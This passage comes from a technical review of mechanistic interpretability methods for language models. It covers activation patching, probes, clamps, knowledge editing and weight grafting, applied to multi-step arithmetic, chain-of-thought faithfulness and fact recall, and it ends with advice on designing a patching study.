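Replacing the whole state at the city's token would not have been enough, because it transfers the city as well as the country, and later layers could have derived the country from the city. The clamp is better evidence because it leaves the copy of the name in place. Swapping two cities in the same country did not change the answer, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

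Replacing the last token's state has no effect up to layer 20, but at layer 24 it produces the other capital every time. By then the model has completed the second step, so the patch transfers the answer.

This experiment does not show that the clamp can detect values with weaker signals. The country's signal is strong, and 99% of it remained after the copy was removed. Values in arithmetic are often much harder to separate from their inputs.

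### A value too faint to settle

Ouro-1.4B is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers up to four times. Developers hope the extra passes work like hidden reasoning steps. Shalev Merin gave it word problems like this one: Maya has 30 stickers, receives 30 more and uses 13. The answer is a + b − c, so the model never writes the intermediate value, a + b.

Just before Ouro wrote the answer's last digit, each function accounted for a tiny share of the remaining variation in the state:

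| | Share for a + b | Share for a − b |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that need a + b | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Problems that need a − b | 0.1% | 0.8% |

This gives D₊ = 0.2, D₋ = 0.7 and I = 0.45. The functions that the problems needed have an average share of 0.7, so the ratio is about 64% (63% using unrounded values). This is well above the threshold, so the state follows the operation.

That still does not show that Ouro added first and subtracted afterwards. The answer is a + b − c, so adding c back gives a + b, and no probe could distinguish a state that held the sum from one that held the finished answer and a copy of c. A clamp could in principle distinguish them, but replacing the directions for a + b during the first three loops changed the digit in only about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the answer's own directions. Shalev Merin leaves open whether Ouro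 uses the sum.

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that probes could read carries from Olmo-3-7B while it worked through addition problems. Dalton then tried to change a carry from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, in problems where this should alter exactly one digit of the answer. Distributed alignment search produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 test pairs in the fully trained model, and in 1.6% at an earlier stage of training. Patching the eight tokens before the relevant calculation never produced it.

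These failures do not show that the model ignores carries. It may spread them over many positions, store them non-linearly, or add without using carries in the way taught in school. Dalton acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish these explanations from a poor choice of where to intervene. In the two-step questions about capitals, by contrast, the same clamp had worked at another token, so its failure at the last token was informative.

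### When sub-answers form

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied when a model computes intermediate values in a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The model restates the equation for B, writes B = 5, and substitutes that value to get A = 6.

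Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for each token position and layer, and counted a value as derived once a probe could decode it with more than 90% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe accuracy before the chain of thought was 50.5% for B and 17.9% for A. During the chain, accuracy reached 100% for B and 97.4% for A. The other eight models tested showed the same pattern. They conclude that the models compute the answer while writing the chain, not while reading the question.

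The threshold is hard to justify because a value can be present and still fall below it, as Shalev Merin's results show. In a version of this task, the same kind of probe decoded one of the operands with only 59% accuracy at the end of the question, while the minimal-pair probe decoded it perfectly there.

Kudo and colleagues also used patching, replacing the states for one equation at a time, in blocks of four layers, with states from a different problem. Patching the chain often changed the final answer, while patching the question had little effect. The output depended mainly on the most recent place where the necessary information appeared.

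The format partly explains this recency. The researchers kept the text of the chain fixed while they patched, and the chain repeats the equation for B. Even if the patch changes B's equation in the question, the model can read the original again a few tokens later. When Shalev Merin used a shorter chain that did not repeat the equation, replacing the state at the end of the equation in the question changed the written sub-answer in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the directions for the copied operand had the same effect, while replacing only the sub-answer's own directions had an effect in just 2%. So the model depends on its earlier states but mostly takes an operand from them, which supports the conclusion that it computes the sub-answer later.

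### Answering without a chain

When the model answers directly, it cannot postpone the calculation until it writes the chain. Shalev Merin tested whether it carries the sub-answer forward, using pairs like this one:

- Target: a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1, so b = 4 and a = 6
- Source: a = 1 + b, b = 4 + 1, so b = 5 and a = 6

Five tokens lie between the equation for b and the token just before the answer. The patch replaced the whole state at all five, after every layer, with the states from the source run. If these positions carried the sub-answer 5, the target run would add its own 2 and output 7, which is the answer to neither prompt. The test uses the same logic as request-patching, and replacing whole states does not require finding the right directions.

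Qwen2.5-7B gave the predicted output in only 0.2–0.3% of 1,000 pairs of each type (one type for each operand in b's equation). When Shalev Merin replaced the operand's own token instead, the model gave the predicted output in 88–90% of pairs. The design could therefore detect the effect, and the model does not carry the sub-answer on its own through those five positions.

It might still carry the finished answer, which this test would miss because both prompts have the answer 6. Another set of pairs kept the first number the same:

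- Target: a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1, so a = 6
- Source: a = 2 + b, b = 4 + 1, so a = 7

Now the output is 7 whether the states carry an operand, the sub-answer or the answer. Patching the same five positions gave the source's answer in about 8% of pairs, mostly because of the equals sign just before the answer. Patching the operand's own token gave the source's answer in more than 99% of pairs.

Most of the information therefore goes directly from the operands to the last position. It arrives late, since the operands' tokens still matter through layer 23 of 28. The 8% could come from an early answer, or from copies of the inputs held together at the equals sign. Shalev Merin also cannot rule out that the model has memorised the answers for combinations of three small numbers and never forms a sub-answer. These results come from one model, on single-digit problems that it answered correctly.

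A probe would have suggested a different explanation. It predicted the sub-answer from the state at the last token of the question with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value, but replacing that entire state had almost no effect on the answer.

### Patching from a written chain

School word problems are harder to analyse because the researcher does not know in advance what each state should contain. Mehrafarin and colleagues patched states from written reasoning into a direct answer to the same question, so their results can't show whether a patch transferred the answer or useful intermediate work. The text the model wrote after each patch gives some indirect evidence.

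| What Llama 3.1 8B wrote after the patch | Share of patches from the first quarter of the chain | Share from the last quarter | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 21.9% | 9.8% | 62.5% |
| Equations only | 19.5% | 15.3% | 51.8% |
| Abbreviated reasoning | 8.6% | 5.9% | 36.6% |
| Final answer only | 32.9% | 48.6% | 10.8% |

If a patched-in state held the answer in a usable form, the model should have been able to write the answer at once. But when the patched model answered without showing its working, it was correct only 10.8% of the time, little better than its 8.7% without a patch. Most of the success came from patches that made the model solve the problem in writing.

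The type of token mattered too. Patches from verbs led to full reasoning 30.4% of the time, while patches from operands, quantities and the results of calculations mostly led to a bare number, which was usually wrong. The gap in success was even larger in Qwen 2.5 7B, at 47.4% for verbs and 11.9% for results. One would most expect to find a carried subtotal or answer in the operand, quantity and result tokens, so their low figures count against answer transfer as the main explanation.

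Some patches probably transferred the answer. In Llama, patches using states from numbers outside calculations, such as the 18 in "Answer: 18", succeeded 32.3% of the time, and Mehrafarin and colleagues attribute this to how often such numbers are the final answer. When they allowed the model fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, states from the last quarter of the chain recovered the most answers, though only after a search over at least 50 combinations of token and layer. When the model could generate more tokens, a single location in the first quarter was enough to solve 71–80% of the problems.

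One source run gave a wrong answer to a problem that asked how many additional hours a plane would need to fly another 2,000 miles. It correctly calculated 5 hours, then subtracted 3 and answered 2. Patching in a state from the word "Rate", near the start of that chain, made the target run work through the calculation and stop at 5. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so this state could not contain anything from the later calculation. Unless the model had already solved the problem silently, the patch must have supplied something other than the answer.

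As suggested earlier, that may have been only an instruction to work in steps. Another result from the random-vector control fits this explanation. When the researchers rotated the successful states to a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the originals, 67% still worked. A rough instruction seems more likely to survive such a change than an exact number, although the experiment does not test this directly.

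A better control would take the state from the model's reasoning on a different question. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) includes this control in a test that patches selected attention heads on 32 word problems. States from a randomly chosen different question still improved the model's performance. Those states could have contained the right answer only by coincidence, and the paper concludes that the heads partly encode reusable patterns that support reasoning. With so few problems, the evidence is only preliminary.

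Collecting more patches of the original kind would not show whether they transfer the answer or the computation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the same set-up and labels each state by whether patching it in leads to the correct answer. These labels group together states that carry an answer, a plan or an instruction to show working, so a direction that separates successes from failures could reflect any of the three.

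### Taking the chain away

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, ran the experiment in the other direction. They started with a prompt that contained reasoning, and replaced the states at the reasoning tokens with states from a prompt that had none. They then measured how far the log-probability of a given answer fell. For comparison, they patched the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning. Their CoT Mediation Index for a layer is

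(reasoning drop − control drop) / (reasoning drop + control drop)

For example, drops of 3 and 1 give an index of 2/4 = 0.5. The index is set to zero if the control drop is larger or both drops are negligible.

On 20 questions from StrategyQA, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the average score across layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 for the larger phi-4 and zero for Qwen3-4B. On 20 arithmetic problems, DialoGPT-large's scores ranged from 0 to 0.868. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues interpret scores near zero as a sign that the model may be bypassing the written reasoning. They warn, however, that the model may instead have processed the reasoning in earlier layers and moved the result to other positions, in which case patching the reasoning tokens in a later layer would have no effect.

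The control is often too weak because question tokens come before the reasoning, so their states are identical in both runs and patching them changes nothing. This makes it easier for the reasoning tokens to look important. The replacement states can also contain the answer, because they come from the same positions in the shorter prompt, where the answer line immediately follows the question. A patch could therefore remove the reasoning and supply the answer at the same time, and the index would count this as a bypass.

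In all three datasets, the researchers also supplied the reasoning text instead of letting the model write it. For TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, that text was only the sentence "Let's think step by step." The index was close to zero for nearly all of the ten questions, but the text contained no reasoning for the model to bypass.

### Answers that are readable before the chain begins

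The conclusion Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) reach in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* seems to contradict Kudo and colleagues. They trained probes on the last token before the chain of thought to predict which of two answers the model would give. They report the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC exceeded 0.9 in 14 of 20 combinations of model and task, and was almost perfect for detecting anachronisms and judging social behaviour.

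Logical deduction was the exception, with values between 0.69 and 0.88. It was also the task where writing a reasoning chain improved accuracy most, from 65.4% to 89.6% in Gemma 2 9B. The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to. A model can often judge immediately whether a sentence about sports is plausible, but it may have to write out an arithmetic problem to solve it.

Even if an answer is readable, the model may not use it. Cox and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing the chain with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases, so most of these answers evidently did not need the chain. But a misleading chain changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model, so later text can still change an early answer.

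They also added the probe's direction to the model's state while it wrote, to push it towards the opposite answer. This changed more answers than adding a random direction of the same length. Sometimes the model wrote a false premise that supported the opposite answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases it stated true premises and then gave a conclusion that did not follow from them, which suggests that the direction can affect the answer without changing the reasoning.

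These results show that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the model uses it at the token where the probe found it. The researchers added the direction at every token after the prompt, including the answer tokens, and acknowledge that they may only have biased the choice of the final word. They suggest stopping the intervention before the answer begins, which would help separate these possibilities. Even then, the effect could come from states during the chain of thought rather than from a decision made before it.

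## Replacing weights instead of activations

A patched activation does not contain the weights that retrieved a fact, so researchers looking for those weights have to intervene on them directly. They first did this in work on factual recall. Activation patching had suggested where a model stores its facts, and weight edits seemed to confirm it.

### From tracing facts to editing them

After using causal tracing to find influential states at the last token of the subject's name in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues restored the MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring MLP outputs at that token raised the right answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They also restored clean states while holding that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers largely kept theirs,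 which suggests that the early states mattered because of what the middle MLPs computed from them.

Meng and colleagues concluded that a middle-layer MLP receives a representation of the subject and outputs properties that the model has memorised about it. These outputs add up across layers, and attention then copies the total to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well.

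To test this, they developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats an MLP's second matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is a vector that represents the subject, and the value Wk is what the MLP adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes W so that

W_new k = v

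while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible. On 10,000 test facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time.

Tracing had pointed to the middle MLPs, and editing one of them changed the model's answer. But this confirms the location only if edits work less well elsewhere. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each of several layers, it compared a fact's tracing effect at that layer with how much an edit to the layer raised the probability of a new, false answer. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

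Tracing predicts editing success poorly partly because ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, which left little variation to predict. But ROME's high success rates don't fully explain the result. Across four editing methods and five editing goals, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of the strongest links between tracing and editing success appeared when the edit had to restore the true answer on the same noisy input that tracing uses.

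Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing finds where the model's states carry a fact, while editing finds where changing the weights can alter the model's output. An edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem when localizing truthfulness with probes instead of tracing. Of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, they selected the 16 whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed direction to the outputs of these heads made the model more truthful, but adding one at random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like good evidence that the 16 heads had a special role in truthfulness.

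The difference largely disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the edit for each location instead of calculating it from average activations. Trained edits at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the attention output weights throughout the model, but trained edits at 16 random heads often did too. When Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, five worked just as well, and none of the five had scored highly on the probe.

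Each of these single-head edits adds a vector through the chosen head, but the vector's size can depend on the outputs of every head in that layer, so the edit can draw on more than one head. Even so, the results are a strong reason not to treat a successful edit as evidence of location. A trained edit, like a direction found by distributed alignment search, may use a site in a way that the model normally does not.

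### Keeping the state and changing the weights

Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, avoid inventing new weights by borrowing weights that training has already produced. They start with a pretrained model and a fine-tuned copy, which has had further training on new facts. Their method, dynamic weight grafting, runs the pretrained model but swaps in parts of the fine-tuned one at chosen tokens. For component c at token t, the weights are

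- θ_c(pretrained) if γ_c(t) = 0
- θ_c(fine-tuned) if γ_c(t) = 1

The researcher sets each γ to 0 or 1. A component can be a whole layer, an MLP or a single matrix. The program processes one token at a time. It swaps in the chosen weights, runs the model on that token, saves the vectors that later attention heads will read from it, and restores the original weights. Later tokens can therefore use what the grafted weights produced.

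Nief and colleagues argue that an activation patch cannot show whether a fact was extracted or only relayed, because replacing a residual-stream vector overwrites the results of the target run's earlier computation with the source run's. Patching a single component's output overwrites less, but the source run computed that output from its own incoming state, which may already have contained the fact.

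A weight graft makes the component work on the state that the target run supplies. Let w be 1 if a component has its fine-tuned weights and 0 if it has its pretrained weights. Let s be 1 if the incoming state contains the new fact and 0 if it does not. The component's output is 1 if it carries the fact. Here are four components that activation patching cannot tell apart:

| Component | Gain from copying in the fine-tuned model's output | Gain from putting fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model | Loss from putting pretrained weights into the fine-tuned model |
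|---|---|---|---|
| Relays the fact: output = s | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Supplies the fact: output = w | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs both: output = ws | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs either: output = max(w,s) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the fine-tuned model, w and s are both 1, so all four components output 1 and patching in that output always succeeds. The two weight swaps together distinguish all four components, but neither swap can do so alone. A failed graft into the pretrained model does not prove that a component only relays, because the component may have learned to process something that another fine-tuned component normally supplies.

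This is a mediation analysis with fine-tuning as the treatment. Fine-tuning affects a component's output directly, by changing its weights, and indirectly, by changing the state that reaches it. Here a is the fine-tuned model, a' is the pretrained one, and the mediator M is the incoming state. Grafting the component's fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model measures the pure direct effect, Y(a,M(a')) − Y(a'). Restoring its pretrained weights in the fine-tuned model measures the total direct effect, Y(a) − Y(a',M(a)). The total direct effect minus the pure direct effect is the interaction. Like separable effects, this analysis divides a treatment into parts.

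The table describes each component's own output, but an experiment usually measures the model's final answer, which also depends on whether later layers can use that output.

### Two ways to recall a new fact

Nief and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B, Pythia 2.8B, GPT-2 XL and Gemma 1.1 2B. They generated 1,000 invented films with real actors and fine-tuned each model on just under 10,000 short texts about who starred with whom. The main test prompt had the form "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". They counted an answer as correct if the co-star's first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens, partly because the models sometimes gave a higher probability to a film title or a common word such as "the".

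They first replaced every weight at the chosen tokens, in all layers.

| Tokens with fine-tuned weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First actor's name and last token | Full or nearly full fine-tuned accuracy in all four models |
| Last token only | 53% in Gemma, against 100% for the fully fine-tuned model |
| First actor's name only | 28% in GPT-2 XL |
| All tokens except the first actor's name and the last token | Near zero in all four models |

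Nief and colleagues describe two pathways. In the enrichment pathway, the model adds facts about an actor to the states at the actor's name and retrieves them at later tokens. In the recall pathway, the model produces the fact at the last token, just before it answers.

The result for the last token is good evidence of extraction. In that experiment, pretrained weights processed Brad Pitt's name and everything else before the last token. The pretrained model was not trained on the invented pairings, so those earlier states could not contain the co-star. The fact must have come from the fine-tuned weights at the last token. An activation patch at the same token would have succeeded even if attention had only copied the answer from the actor's name.

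Grafting only at the actor's name reverses these roles. The fine-tuned weights must then supply the fact, and the pretrained weights are enough, at least in some cases, to find it and turn it into an answer. In those cases, the last token relays a fact that it could not produce itself.

The last row is the complement test, which keeps pretrained weights at the two important positions and uses fine-tuned weights at every other token. The successful grafts alone show only that fine-tuned weights at the two positions are sufficient, and other tokens might be able to do the same job. The near-zero result in the complement test shows that the model needs fine-tuned weights in at least one of the two positions.

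In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, using fine-tuned weights at every token except those in the actor's name worked much better than using them only at the last token. Nief and colleagues suspect that the tokens between the name and the last token also extract facts, which the last token then collects, but they leave this possibility for later work.

The pattern was similar when the actors were also invented, and when the researchers shuffled the casts of real films so that the new facts contradicted old ones. The pattern also held for a question that ended in "An actor named", so the last token does not have to be a preposition such as "with". Gentler fine-tuning, with a lower learning rate and some unrelated text, made each pathway weaker on its own.

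To test less artificial text, they fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, and on five rewordings of each. Grafting at the first name and the last token again came close to full fine-tuned accuracy, and grafting everywhere else did no better than the pretrained model. Each pathway alone was weaker than with the invented films. The test is also less controlled, because the original training data may have mentioned some of the films before their release.

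### Which weights supply the fact

Replacing every weight at a token still leaves many candidates. During fine-tuning, a model learns the form of the task as well as particular facts, so Nief and colleagues compared two fine-tuned models that had both learned the form. They called the one that had also learned the facts under test the relation model, and the other the task model.

One version of this comparison uses the "reversal curse", in which language models trained on a statement in one direction tend not to learn it in the other. A model that has only seen "Werner Herzog starred in a movie with Nicolas Cage" may fail to name Herzog when asked about Cage. Nief and colleagues trained the task model on one order of the names and the relation model on both. They then moved weights from the relation model to the task model at the last token only.

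In Gemma and Llama 3, which have the stronger recall pathways, grafting only the MLPs and the output projection worked almost as well as grafting the MLPs and the whole attention mechanism. The output projection is the matrix that converts the combined results of a layer's attention heads into the vector added to the residual stream. Leaving it out reduced top-five accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3. The layers in the last quarter of the model accounted for most of the recovery.

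Nief and colleagues suggest that the output projection learns to trigger recall in the MLPs of the final layers. The loss of accuracy fits this explanation, but it would also occur if the projection wrote part of the answer itself. The experiment more clearly suggests that the other attention weights, which determine where heads attend and what they read, did not need to learn the particular facts, as long as they had learned the task.

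Another experiment combined weights from three models. The researchers started with the pretrained model and replaced weights in the second half of the layers at the last token, using the task model's attention weights and the relation model's output projections and MLPs. They also used the task model's attention weights at the first actor's name. Accuracy reached 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama 3. When they used the task model's MLPs at the name instead of its attention weights, accuracy was about the same as when they replaced weights only at the last token.

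In this experiment, the weights at the actor's name came from a model that had never been trained on the tested facts, yet they improved recall. They may have put the name into a form that was easier to use at the last token. So some of the benefit of grafting at the name in the earlier experiments may come from learning the task rather than from storing facts about the actor.

These results differ from earlier experiments in which disabling attention harmed factual recall more than disabling the MLPs. Nief and colleagues attribute the difference to the method, since disabling an attention layer removes everything it relays, including facts that other components retrieved. A weight graft can leave the relay working while changing only what the layer has learned.

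### Weight Patching and instruction following

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to a broader ability. Their two models are a base model and the version its developers tuned to follow instructions. They mainly study Llama 3.2 3B, but also test larger Llama models and other model families. The tasks come from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing entirely in capital letters or using no commas.

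A single next token says little about whether a model will obey such an instruction throughout a long answer, so Sun and colleagues use an internal measure. They record the tuned model's state on prompts with and without the instruction and average the difference. The result is a direction associated with following that instruction. F is the similarity between a model's state and this direction. The score for a component is

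(F(base with the component's tuned weights) − F(base)) / (F(tuned) − F(base))

averaged over prompts. This is the same recovery fraction that activation patching uses, but both models receive the same prompt and only the weights of one component change. The components are attention heads and individual MLP neurons.

Sun and colleagues also patched activations from the tuned model into the base model, using the same prompts and the same measure F. The two methods ranked the components very differently. On the capital-letters task, activation patching gave higher ranks to attention heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons, while Weight Patching gave higher ranks to neurons in the early layers. The two sets of top-ranked components overlapped only slightly.

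The relay in the earlier table would produce this disagreement. If early neurons form a signal and middle heads collect it, patching a head's activation transfers the signal. Grafting the head's weights does not, because the base model's early neurons have not produced the signal. Sun and colleagues interpret the results this way. However, grafting only a middle head that had learned to process the signal would also fail, as it does for the component in the table that needs both.

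The follow-up tests are consistent with this interpretation. Disabling a few of the heads ranked highly by activation patching reduced performance sharply, but putting those heads' tuned weights into the base model restored little. The neurons ranked highly by Weight Patching did well on both tests. This comparison somewhat favours Weight Patching, since it also selected the neurons by restoring tuned weights. The comparison is still informative because the follow-up measured whether the model obeyed the instruction, while the selection used only the internal direction.

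Sun and colleagues also traced which neurons supply the top 20 heads from activation patching. On average across tasks in the 3B model, Weight Patching had directly found about 35% of the neurons traced from a head, and 54% for the best-matching head. This supports a link between the two groups, but the tracing method gives extra weight to neurons whose parameters changed a lot during tuning, so some overlap would probably occur anyway.

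Testing every neuron exactly took about 25 hours for the 3B model and about 20 days for a 13B model. A faster approximation multiplies the change in each weight by the slope of F with respect to that weight, then adds up the products for the component. This takes less than half a minute even for the 13B model, but only about 49% of that model's top 1,000 neurons under the approximation are also on the exact list, compared with 80% for the 3B model. Sun and colleagues therefore use the approximation to choose candidates for exact tests.

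Even exact scores for single components can miss joint effects, as in activation patching. Disabling a fairly small group of the early neurons could make performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour.

### What a weight swap can miss

Both methods need two closely related models with the same architecture, so they cannot show where an existing model retrieves the location of the Eiffel Tower unless a researcher also has a version that has not learned it. An earlier training checkpoint might provide one, but it would usually differ in many other ways too. Nief and colleagues found pathways for facts learned in fine-tuning, and a model may handle facts from its original training differently.

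A swap also detects only what differs between the two models. When the graft is at the actor's name, some pretrained component must deliver the answer, but no graft identifies it because fine-tuning did not have to change it. Activation patching likewise cannot detect anything that two prompts share. The models may also differ in more than the behaviour under study. Instruction tuning changes tone, format and much else, so Sun and colleagues rely on their chosen direction to separate following one instruction from the rest.

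Combining weights from two models can also cause failures that neither model has on its own. Nief and colleagues found that grafted models sometimes put most of their probability on punctuation or words like "the", perhaps because the mixed components produced states that the later layers could not process. In Gemma, grafting only the output projection and the MLPs worked better than grafting the whole layer. A failed graft is therefore weak evidence that a component lacks the fact. Counting any answer in the top five as correct hides some of these failures. Activation patching can cause a similar problem by creating divergent states.

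A successful graft is ambiguous in a different way, because the grafted component passes its output to everything downstream. Replacing all the weights at one token can replace both an early layer that retrieves the fact and later layers that only carry it forward. Testing smaller groups of weights helps, but even a single grafted neuron may start a process that other components complete.

How much this matters depends on what the unmodified model already encodes. Pretrained weights cannot complete the retrieval of an invented film's cast, because they never encoded it. But when Sun and colleagues added their direction to the base model's states, without changing any weights, the model recovered part of the tuned model's ability to follow instructions. The base model evidently already had some of the mechanisms for this. The early neurons that Weight Patching finds may therefore mainly activate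 those mechanisms, while weights that tuning barely changed carry out much of the computation.

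## Designing a patching study

Suppose a language model reads "(5 + 2) × 6 =" and answers 42 without writing any working. A researcher wants to know whether the model forms the subtotal 7 before the last token of the prompt, the equals sign, and whether its answer depends on that subtotal. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that the subtotal forms that early. It found that when models do arithmetic without written reasoning, the meaningful computation happens late and only at the last token, which collects information from the other tokens in a few middle layers.

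Patching can test whether this holds for a particular model and type of problem, but most of the important decisions come before the first patch.

### Wording the claim

"The model computes the subtotal first" could mean that a probe can read the subtotal, or that particular weights do the addition. Patching can test a narrower claim about problems of the form (x ± y) × z that the model answers correctly without writing out intermediate steps. The claim is that the states between y and the equals sign carry x ± y, and that the answer depends on those states. Finding out which weights do the arithmetic would require changing the weights, for example by weight grafting.

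This claim concerns both the problem's effect on the states and the states' effect on the answer. *A Guideline for Reporting Mediation Analyses of Randomized Trials and Observational Studies* (AGReMA; Lee, Cashin and colleagues, 2021) recommends always reporting these two effects separately. *A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* checked epidemiological papers against AGReMA and found that they commonly estimated the effect on the mediator, but most gave no estimate of the mediator's effect on the outcome. A probing study has the same gap if it shows that a subtotal can be read from the states but doesn't measure how the states affect the answer.

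### Choosing the runs

Epidemiologists sometimes design an ideal trial first, then define the effect as a difference between two of its arms. Moreno-Betancur, Moran and colleagues (2019) use this approach in *Mediation effects that emulate a target randomised trial* to study adolescents who self-harm, who may be more likely to be in financial hardship in their mid-thirties. They ask which policy in young adulthood would help most. In one arm of their imaginary trial, cannabis use among people who had self-harmed falls to the level of their peers. In another, more of them finish university. The trial has ten arms because it covers four mediators and three policy questions.

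No one has data from such programmes, so Moreno-Betancur and colleagues emulated the arms with data on 1,786 Australians. The most promising policy, university completion, removed 0.9 points of a 7.2-point difference in hardship, and the uncertainty ranges for both figures included zero. They also had to assume that each programme would affect hardship only by shifting the mediators, which they could not check without a real programme.

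A researcher studying a network can run every arm. The study of subtotals needs these:

| Run | Prompt | Replaced states | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (5 + 2) × 6 = | None | Baseline answer, 42 |
| Source | (8 − 4) × 6 = | None | Baseline answer, 24 |
| Early patch | Target | ")" and "×", from the source | Is the subtotal available before the model reads the multiplier? |
| Full patch | Target | ")", "×" and "6", from the source | Are these states enough to change the answer? |
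| Reverse patch | Source | ")", "×" and "6", from the target | Does the model need these states? |
| Same-subtotal patch | Target | ")" and "×", from (8 − 1) × 6 = | Does anything other than the subtotal change the answer? |

The plan assumes that the tokeniser gives each digit and symbol its own token. Each patch replaces the whole state after every layer, so the target's own values cannot reappear at those positions. If the source is a and the target is a', the full patch measures the PIE and the reverse patch measures the NIE. Any difference between the PIE and the NIE is the interaction effect.

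The early patch matters most because it cannot work by transferring the answer. Attention never brings in information from later tokens, so the states at ")" and "×" cannot contain the multiplier or the finished answer. The state at "6" can contain the answer, so a successful full patch may have transferred only that. A failed full patch is more informative, because it suggests that these states do not supply a subtotal, an answer or a complete set of operands on their own.

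### Choosing the prompts

Each account of what the early patch carries predicts a different output:

| What the states at ")" and "×" carry | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | 42 |
| The first number | (8 + 2) × 6 = 60 |
| The second number | (5 + 4) × 6 = 54 |
| The sign | (5 − 2) × 6 = 18 |
| Both numbers | (8 + 4) × 6 = 72 |
| The first number and the sign | (8 − 2) × 6 = 36 |
| The sign and the second number | (5 − 4) × 6 = 6 |
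| The subtotal, or both numbers and the sign | 4 × 6 = 24 |

Many pairs don't separate the accounts this well. If the source were (9 − 4) × 6, a state that carried the 9 and the minus sign would give (9 − 2) × 6 = 42, the same answer as a state that carried nothing. A short program can calculate every prediction for each pair and discard pairs where two predictions match.

If the prompt continues after the multiplier, for example with "Answer:", the extra tokens could hold the finished answer. To test those positions, the researcher needs pairs with equal answers and pairs with different answers, both of which Shalev Merin used. An equal-answer source could be (9 + 5) × 3 = 42. If the patch carried over the subtotal, the result would be 14 × 6 = 84.

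### Corruption and metric

The source in this plan is another ordinary problem. The main alternative is to add random noise to the token embeddings, as in causal tracing. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16, but swapping in a similar subject produced a much weaker one.

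They suspected that noise disrupts the model's internal workings as well as removing information, and found some evidence for this in the indirect object task. On normal prompts, the name movers gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. With noise, they gave the two names 26% and 21%. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only about half of the logit difference, compared with all of it when the corruption was a swapped name.

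Shalev Merin's later measurements provide another reason to swap tokens instead of adding noise. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, noise about the size of a token embedding barely reached the last token of the prompt. Replacing a word with a different one had 10–25 times as much effect there, measured by the squared size of the change and adjusted for the size of the input change.

Zhang and Nanda also showed that it matters which token is changed. When they changed the second mention of the repeated name, patching missed most of the name movers, but when they changed the other two names, it revealed all three name movers. In the subtotal study, the multiplier is the same in both prompts, so patching will not reveal components that only process the multiplier.

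Zhang and Nanda preferred the logit difference to probability as a metric, partly because probability can hide components that work against the right answer. In one of their tests, the corrupted run gave the right name a probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points, and they missed one of the two negative name movers. The logit difference still suits a choice between two known answers, but here the patched model could give any of eight, so the main metric should be the share of pairs in which the model writes exactly the predicted number. The researcher should read the whole number, because many models write one digit at a time, so 24 and 28 begin with the same token. The researcher should also record the probability of each predicted number, because a patch can make 24 more likely without changing what the model writes.

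Their experiments covered only denoising, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. They advised patching single layers before groups of layers, because patching several MLPs together gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the separate effects. The subtotal study patches all layers at once, so its results apply to token positions, not to individual layers.

### Control donors

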